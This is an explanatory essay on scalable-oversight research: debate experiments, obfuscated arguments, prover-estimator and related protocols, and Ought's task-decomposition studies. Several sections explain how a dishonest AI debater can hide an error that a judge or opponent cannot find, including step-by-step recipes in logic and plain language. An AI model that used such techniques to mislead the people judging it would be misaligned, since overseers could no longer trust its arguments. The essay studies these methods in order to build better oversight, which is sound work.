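Better rules helped little if judges did not read carefully. In 2020 the team recruited judges through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, and again got poor judgments, apparently at least in part because of inattention and weak critical reasoning. Barnes and Christiano then gave candidates a short test of attention and critical reasoning, and a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates. They accepted only people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one of the easy physics problems wrong.

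This selects for judges who can follow an argument but can't work out the answer for themselves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability, so using careful judges makes a failure harder to blame on them. However, a success with such judges would not show that debate works for people in general.

Some of the physics problems remained unclear even to the debaters, who could not tell which simplifying assumptions the book intended. Longer wording would not have removed every doubt, so the team added a question-definer, a person with about as much physics knowledge as the judge, who ruled on what the problem meant. The question-definer could read other problems from the same set to learn which assumptions were normal, but saw neither the debate nor the answer. An AI system answering a real user would have no such referee,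 so the trials left out one difficulty that a working system would face.

By August 2020 the team was confident enough to look for outsiders who might find ways to win dishonestly under its debate rules. Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would play against trained honest debaters. OpenAI offered these debaters $30 an hour and ideally wanted them for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. The team planned to start with a small pilot, then bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Such a test could have provided evidence that internal trials could not.

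### No figures for accuracy

The 2020 write-up does not report how often these adversaries won. Neither Barnes and colleagues nor Barnes and Christiano gave an overall accuracy figure, the number of debates or the number of judges, so readers cannot tell how close any set of rules came to 90%. The missing counts matter because a few wrong verdicts would be compatible with meeting that target. If the judges' true accuracy were 90%, they would still get three or more of 20 debates wrong about a third of the time.

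By contrast, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the New York University study that Bowman described, reports judges' accuracy under each condition across 413 debates and consultancies on reading-comprehension questions. It describes OpenAI's trials as small-scale tests on tricky questions, designed to find the limits of debate played as well as possible. It also points out that judges in those trials had no quotations to check and did not interact with the debaters. The lack of interaction applies only to the structured debates. OpenAI's earlier judges could talk to the debaters, and those debates failed as well.

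The lack of figures weakens some conclusions more than others. Anyone who knows the physics can check the iceberg argument. The finding that free-text debate was unreliable is also fairly solid, since the team had good reason to want it to work and gave capable judges plenty of time. The evidence for the repairs is much weaker. The team published reasons why each rule should help and some worked examples, but no comparison of the same questions with and without the rule. Barnes also played both sides in at least one of the debates used as evidence.

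These trials therefore suggest that honesty does not reliably win in an open argument before a careful judge. They do not show how often it wins under the final rules. Barnes and Christiano did not call those rules a success, because a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still presented cross-examination as a way to make debaters commit to their claims, and listed obfuscated arguments as a problem that researchers were working on.

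## Can a debater hide an error that nobody can find?

The rules that OpenAI's team added to its physics debates help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can get around these rules with an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither side can locate.

In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. A few false steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that a search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be.

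A dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument contains an error somewhere, if the argument is long and a few errors would ruin it. The judge then sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed: a complicated argument, one debater who says an error is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who disagrees. Checking a step hardly helps, because it will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

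The honest debater could avoid this problem by persuading the judge that the opponent would have found any error in the honest argument. The opponent's failure to name one would then count in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore include in their definition of the problem that the honest debater can't do this. The debater's claim about the opponent may be untrue, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from experience that a judge can't check.

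Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and that doing so is hard to tell from honest play.

### Two worked examples

Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge, and nobody had factored it when they wrote. Fast tests can still show that such a number is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, without finding the factors. The honest debater runs one of these tests and defends it in two steps, claiming first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies a composite result is always correct.

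The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none. The debater chooses *X* so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. At least one of the two claims is false. An honest debater who could reliably say which one could factor the number by repeating the choice on smaller and smaller ranges. The dishonest debater meanwhile says that one of the two steps in the honest proof is wrong, without knowing which.

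Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof of a test is much easier than factoring. If so, failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments like the dishonest one. But Barnes and Christiano thought the two kinds of argument would be harder to tell apart in practical cases, and noted that incorrect mathematical proofs have sometimes passed as correct for years.

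A second example, from formal logic, shows how easily a debater can hide an error. Suppose the dishonest debater must defend a false statement *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that, as far as either side knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". The implication is false only if *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on whether *A* is true.

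The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements *B* and *C*. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false:

| If *A* is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* |
| true | *C* is true | *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) |

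If the statements are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further level of splitting doubles the number of claims, so *d* levels give 2^*d* claims, only one of which is false. With ten levels, a judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. To go straight to it, the honest debater would have to settle ten statements in a row, all of which the dishonest debater chose because they were uncertain and does not have to settle.

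Barnes and Christiano gave a similar recipe for ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be something an honest debater might say, and substantive enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make it easy to argue for a false answer.

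### Honest arguments can be just as fragile

A judge could guard against this by rejecting every long argument that a single error would ruin, but that would also mean rejecting many honest arguments about physics. Barnes and Christiano published two partly expanded honest arguments, each of which already had around 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. On claims that a judge could decide, the debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

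Even that would not be enough for a firm conclusion. If an argument needs thirty steps to be true, and the judge believes each one at 99%, independence gives

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74,

so the judge should be only about 74% confident in the conclusion. At 96% per step, the result is 29%. Reaching 95% overall takes about 99.8% per step. The outcome can therefore depend on whether a layperson puts a claim about buoyancy at 96% or 99.8%, and few people can judge probabilities that finely. The calculation is too pessimistic if errors tend to occur together, but the judge would need some way of knowing that they do.

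### Why the theoretical reach of debate shrinks

The results for PSPACE and NEXP rely on debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which branch of an exponentially long argument contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have such power. They hoped a model would learn compact ways of thinking that served the same purpose, and would explain them to the judge only where a dispute arose. Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope because the dishonest debater chooses how to divide up the problem. A model's way of thinking may let it answer the question immediately without helping it find the false step in someone else's argument.

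Without that hope, debate falls back to MA, which stands for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin writes a proof whose length grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and Arthur checks it in limited time, using coin tosses. Arthur must accept true claims with probability above two-thirds and false ones with probability below one-third.

In the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes said that having both sides write out their whole arguments was close to how she imagined running debate in practice, even though it would limit debate to problems in the complexity class MA.

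Iterated amplification has the same problem, even though it has no opposing debater. Barnes explained in the comments that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a question split into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. A tree built on such a split may lead to a wrong answer, and it can't always be told apart from a good tree without examining the whole tree.

### The evidence from physics

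As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without reading every claim. They had also seen the tactic in free-text debates, but dishonest debaters had so many other tricks there that it was harder to say how much this one contributed.

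A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball-on-a-string example doubted every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. Barnes answered "Not systematically" and said she would be excited for people to do such experiments.

This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because the people who failed to find the errors were mostly working on the project. A physicist who saw the arguments for the first time might find them quickly. Testing this would not be difficult. Researchers could give several physicists the published trees mixed with some sound ones, and record how often and how fast they find the false step. If the physicists succeeded, the problem would look much less general. Barnes warned that such a result might not carry over to AI systems, since models may be able to build these arguments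 even if people aren't naturally good at it.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by requiring a complete argument. In the simplest version of their protocol, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and Alice wins if it is correct.

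Here Bob can always find a false step, because each step is small enough for him to predict how a human would judge it, and he has time to check them all. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem directly would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. If people's judgements vary, Alice states the probability of a "yes", and Bob can challenge it by having the judge collect a sample of answers.

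Doubly-efficient debate therefore spares the judge from reading the whole argument, but Alice still has to write it. For a legal contract, a person might check only a few sentences, while the model would have to justify every passage in steps that a person could follow. The method does not help an expert who knows the answer but can't produce such a justification.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up paper, explains why this matters for AI systems. A model might use learned shortcuts to answer a question in a few steps, while an explanation that people could check might be as long as all the model's training text. Suppose the short argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. Explaining them all would take a million steps. If Alice instead writes the short argument and explains only the step that Bob disputes, she needs 2,000.

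But this brings back the obfuscated argument. Alice can fill the short version with claims that neither debater can evaluate, one of which is false. Bob then doesn't know which one to dispute, and he would have to examine all 1,000 explanations to be sure of catching her.

The follow-up post considers letting Bob expose this kind of bluff with a problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes himself and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she claims to know them and gets them wrong, he has shown that she can't do what her argument requires. But Bob can't prepare a test for some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, because finding even one puzzle together with its solution is hard. A reader also objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the test question. The reply conceded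 that nobody on the project could yet define when two problems were similar enough for her answer to count as evidence.

In the same discussion, another reader suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances. A liar has to spread the chance of error over many claims without contradicting any of them, which is easy when the problem is factoring a number but may be hard elsewhere. The reply was that weaker forms are probably common. Whenever debaters are asked to find the best of something, they can offer the best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more resources can often expose this, but with factoring, the gap between having no idea and finding the answer is very wide.

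Later work further reduced what the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In its basic protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads the location, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* operations, this takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

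They also proved that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. So in theory, the judge's time need not be what makes debate impractical. The result doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob therefore always finds the wrong operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

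### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

The prover-estimator protocol takes a different approach and no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define it roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
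3. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If they are inconsistent with his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If they are inconsistent in the other direction, she loses points.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

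Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick the false one and would usually fail. Under the newer rules, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, he is off by about one point in the next round. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from an argument she doesn't understand.

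Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer who can't find the bug in a large piece of code can still say that it probably has one and ask for tests. A programmer who understands the code can supply enough tests to show that the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable, but one who has only made the code confusing can't.

They prove that for any dishonest strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that takes computing power comparable to hers and keeps her average reward close to zero, even if her arguments are obfuscated. They also prove that if Alice is honest, she can secure a positive reward whatever Bob does, but only if she can answer all her own subclaims and her way of splitting the problem is stable.

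Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have too large an effect on the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, must be wrong. In the worst case, a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong at the same time. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to be false, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

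If the conclusion instead needs all of *q* subclaims to be true, one false subclaim in a random place overturns it. Each subclaim then has only a 1/*q* chance of being false, so ρ is *q*. The obfuscated arguments have this form, but so do mathematical proofs and many of the honest physics arguments. A dishonest Bob can defeat a true argument of this kind by casting slight doubt on every step. The protocol doesn't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

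An earlier preprint defined the stability condition in terms of each subclaim's probability given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state other limits. The guarantee applies on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still get an individual one wrong. The bound on Bob's computing power grows by a factor of more than eight with each subclaim added to a split. For ten subclaims, it includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find the strategy another way. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving added that Bob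 must have roughly the same knowledge as Alice. A stronger model could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

Barnes wrote there that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen the problem as recognising honest arguments that look obfuscated. A judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many true ones. She wanted a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a mistake. They would know for the proof of a primality test, because they have concepts that let them quickly judge a proposed lemma, but they would not know for a search for factors.

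This criticism is fair, but the new protocol still gives an honest debater a way to win without finding the error, and it rewards a model for choosing a stable argument whenever it has one. The protocol's usefulness depends on how often models have such arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that enough independent evidence for a conclusion always makes a stable argument possible, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Barnes mentioned unsupervised translation as a likely counterexample. A model that has learned a language only by reading text in it may translate well but have no compact argument that the translation is right. She allowed that such cases might be rare.

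### Fragile arguments and the limits of any protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one at random, with more weight on those that matter most, and the debate continues from there.

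For example, Alice might say that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support some assumption, when most do not. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks one of her two-thirds at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't support the assumption. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single mistake could change the result and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out, but the rules let him reject that argument without checking any.

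After *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, this minimum is one in 1,024, and Bob would need about 3,000 repetitions to catch the claim 95% of the time. Checking everything at 99 papers per round would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Honesty is also the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does, and Bob never has to work out which subclaims are false.

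But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that only asks people for verdicts can do fundamentally better, because the number of verdicts it needs must grow in proportion to ρ^*d*. In the logic example, both parts of each split have to be true, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree. The new protocol is therefore no better in this example than checking claims at random.

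Barnes and Christiano described much the same boundary informally in 2020, when they wrote that judges could trust only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Later theory has made that boundary precise and shown how to use debate well within it. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might work beyond it by relying on some known structure in human judgement, or on Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't have such a protocol.

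If the argument is robust, a second debater may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, constructed protocols in which one untrusted AI system convinces a judge who spot-checks a few of its steps. The protocols work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. They require a description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can split her claims during the debate. Still, they weaken the case for competition between debaters in the situations where debate is safe from obfuscated arguments.

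### An attempt to train the protocol

These theorems describe what good players can achieve, but a training method still has to produce such players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol.

The experiment used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small for this kind of task. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. Larger models stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each final claim.

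Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from its starting model. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters gave similar results, although the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

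Guan and Hou's results support their conclusion that the incentives in the theory don't automatically produce good behaviour in training. Their claim that the failure was structural, and not merely a matter of scale, is harder to accept because all three models were small, the debates were short and the judge's verdicts were noisy. Their abstract also reports that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much.

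The experiment provides even less evidence about hidden errors. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computing power and included no arguments with deliberately concealed flaws. They wrote that the results should not be taken to refute the protocol, and recommended making the judge's verdicts, the subclaims and the estimator reliable before testing the protocol on deep arguments with a hidden mistake.

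## Can hard tasks be cut into pieces that need little context?

Factored cognition depends on pieces that make sense on their own, and so does every protocol in which a debater splits a claim into subclaims. Between 2018 and January 2020, Ought ran experiments on whether people can cut hard tasks into such pieces.

Formal problems can be cut into pieces that need little context. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built software that stored each small step a person took in answering a question and reused it when the same situation recurred. He tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After he worked through two short expressions by hand, the software could evaluate every other expression by itself. Any computation can therefore be split into steps that a person can do without seeing the whole problem. It was much less clear whether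 the same holds for tasks people do without knowing the procedure, such as understanding a passage of text.

### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. A participant opened a workspace containing one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions, which became new workspaces for other people. In most sessions, people had 90 seconds per workspace. A scheduling program held back each question until its subquestions had answers. Ought had planned to have a person assign the work, but that was harder than expected.

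Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took groups at least one to two hours when they divided the work. Since the sessions lasted an hour, the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question.

Ought found that the 90-second time limit made people frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting the amount of text going into and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters. A text limit is also closer to the hypothesis, which concerns how much context a person needs, not how fast they read. Ought also added "oracles", people with full background knowledge and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting tasks works, and left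 the ones where this was in doubt to the other participants. Ought provisionally concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the core of the problem.

### Ten minutes at a programming puzzle

In the relay experiments that same autumn, players took turns at mathematical programming puzzles from Project Euler, a public collection. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. Ought reported in December 2018 that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total and solving four. A later count gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with the same numbers of problems and solutions.

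Solving four out of 40 problems is a better result than it seems, because many relays stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. The organisers expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and a relay to take longer. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns. Ought also pointed out that some players could not have solved the problems alone, which makes it hard to blame the failures on the division of work.

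The individual relays are more informative. The longest had 41 players and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that no one had fixed. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. One of the solved puzzles took only three turns. One participant remembered making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear and self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In a few other turns, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes.

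This fits the idea that people can work on small pieces of a task once someone has found a good way to divide it. But every player in a relay could read the whole problem and all the notes, so nobody had to work without context. The experiment mostly measured how well strangers take over each other's unfinished work.

### From dividing the work to dividing the checking

In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. It also argued that experts, and models trained on whole tasks, can already answer many questions well, so there is little point in rebuilding their answers from small pieces.

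The trees of subquestions had also become far too large. Oracles could replace most of the branches, but someone then had to choose which branches to leave open. A good way to choose is to let an adversary look for a place where the split fails, which is already close to factored evaluation. Ought's last reason was that a record of how people split a task can train a model to imitate them, but it does not show how bad an imperfect imitation is.

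In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 100 words. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other gave a plausible wrong answer to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round of the same game, with two expert answers and a new judge who had to pick the honest one. The experts could not misquote the review. A branch of questions ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking anything.

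If every judge used all six questions, three levels would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. Judges asked far fewer, but one tree was still unfinished after more than two months, when 22 participants had worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. An unfinished tree gives no verdict, so it can't show whether a strategy works. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else, so the game followed a single path through the tree, as debate does.

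Ought had hoped that participants would find good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tactics suited only these particular rules and music reviews. It concluded that a few people, ideally with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategies full-time. It also found that even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so several people would have to do each piece. Ought judged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably. One strategy it collected was to ask each expert at the start for a complete argument in a standard format, and then check the argument in pieces.

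### Movie reviews, one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought experimented with arguments of this kind about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert then chose quotations that counted against each step.

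Each judge saw only one step. Judges of the top step read the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Other judges saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 of which were for true claims. Of the judgments, 1,552 concerned the full arguments, which had about four steps each. The others concerned shorter versions, including the bare claim, on which judges did no better than chance.

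Ought combined the results using a weakest-link rule, which accepted a claim only if every step passed. Judges often disagreed about a step, so Ought compared a chosen percentile of their estimates with a threshold. Suppose four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the step fails, and so does the whole argument, even if every other step is excellent.

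The results depended heavily on these two settings. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the rule accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
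| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the settings in the top row, the rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%. Even if Ought had chosen them beforehand, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, because the test included only 49 arguments.

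The top row also depends on the most suspicious judge. With only a handful of estimates, the first percentile is nearly the same as the lowest estimate, so a single sceptical judge could usually make an argument fail. Ought had not fixed the number of judges per step, and a step with more judges had more chances to fail.

The extra level of argument did not clearly help either. One-step arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, reached an accuracy of 0.65 with their own best settings, and Ought did not consider the difference between the two formats meaningful. The lack of a clear improvement matters because factored cognition is supposed to gain power from adding levels.

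Under the weakest-link rule, adding levels makes a true argument more likely to be rejected. If steps pass or fail independently, a 42% acceptance rate for true claims with about four steps each implies that each step passed about 81% of the time. Ought hoped to move on to arguments with five levels. With three subclaims under every claim, such an argument has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. Each step would then have to pass about 99.3% of the time to still accept 42% of true claims.

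One of the arguments that wrongly passed, at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, concerned a film that China had banned. The false claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political view of Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
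- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Together these sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the politics in particular. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges of the top step overlooked this gap. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

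### Which failures came from the splitting

More context might have helped with the banned film, but it was not essential. The judges of the top step could see all four subclaims but made a reasoning mistake, and Ought could change its rule that rebuttals must be quotations.

In other cases, dividing the task caused the failure. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults. The rest of the review made this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them had graduated from college, but the clues were scattered and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer can recommend a film by describing its scenes sympathetically for two paragraphs, without writing any sentence that would persuade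 a judge who saw only that sentence.

Ought found that ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the rule's 12 rejections of true claims. It thought some of these errors came from fundamental limitations of small trees. But mistakes by the experts who had written the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the 12.

The same mixture of causes appears in all four experiments.

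| Experiment | Trouble from dividing the task | Trouble from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| School reading questions | The extra work of asking and answering subquestions | Rushed 90-second turns, one-hour sessions, few agreed working habits |
| Programming relay | Turns spent on reading notes, bugs that no one could trace in one turn | Too few turns per problem, uneven skill, players who didn't know each other |
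| Music reviews | Trees that grew too large to finish | Tactics that suited only one game, avoidable mistakes by single judges |
| Film reviews | Evidence spread thinly through a text | Quotation-only rebuttals, badly made arguments, unclear instructions |

Ought listed several other cautions about the film review experiment. Its own employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited short arguments. Some participants judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought excluded people who reported that this had influenced them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment.

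Ought reported no comparison with judges who saw a whole four-step argument at once, a more serious gap that its list leaves out. Without that comparison, the figures can't show how much splitting the arguments reduced accuracy. The splitting would have been the problem if such judges had scored 0.95, but if they had also scored 0.69, the problem would have been the arguments themselves.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder and chief executive, wrote during the research that its purpose so far was "to get high-quality feedback on the setup, not to gather object-level data". Consistent with that, the results show that working in small pieces adds a lot of overhead and that some kinds of evidence are lost when a task is split, but not whether a better way of splitting would have solved these problems. They are therefore weaker evidence than Wentworth thought that most hard problems can't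 be split.

### From experiments to Elicit

Ought ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, before Wei Dai asked under Evans's post what had become of the planned experiments. Its next project was Elicit, a software assistant that at first helped people make forecasts. Ought came to think that forecasters mostly needed good research, not better forecasting tools, and then changed Elicit to find and summarise scientific papers.

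OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and it could answer questions and translate without special training for either, as Byun and Stuhlmüller recount in an essay for the OECD about building Elicit. Stuhlmüller called Elicit "the natural continuation" of the experiments with people, because language models could now do the pieces. To answer a scientific question, Elicit could suggest subquestions, find papers on each, answer them from the abstracts and combine the answers.

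Stuhlmüller still thought decomposition might be a safer way to train powerful AI, if it could keep up with training on whole tasks. When people choose the steps, they can inspect each one, whereas a model trained only on final results may reach them in ways nobody understands. He also thought that working on a real product had narrowed the gap between research assumptions and practical use. At one stage, Elicit's summaries misrepresented papers about 10% of the time, which Stuhlmüller called unacceptable.

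The move to Elicit is therefore poor evidence that Ought had given up on the hypothesis. But it does mean the human experiments stopped before anyone fixed the faults Ought had found in them.

### Summaries of whole books

Soon afterwards, OpenAI tested dividing up a natural task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book.

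People supervised every level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They read only the text the model had received for that piece, so they could train the model without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, with two people reading each one. The readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5. On average, though, the summaries were clearly worse than human-written ones, and many read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries of any of the separate pieces, because errors from each level carried over to the next.

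Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had already added some context by giving the model summaries of earlier passages. They expected it to be harder to recover feelings such as love or resentment that a book builds up through many small details, none of them important enough to appear in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with reviews that praised a film only indirectly.

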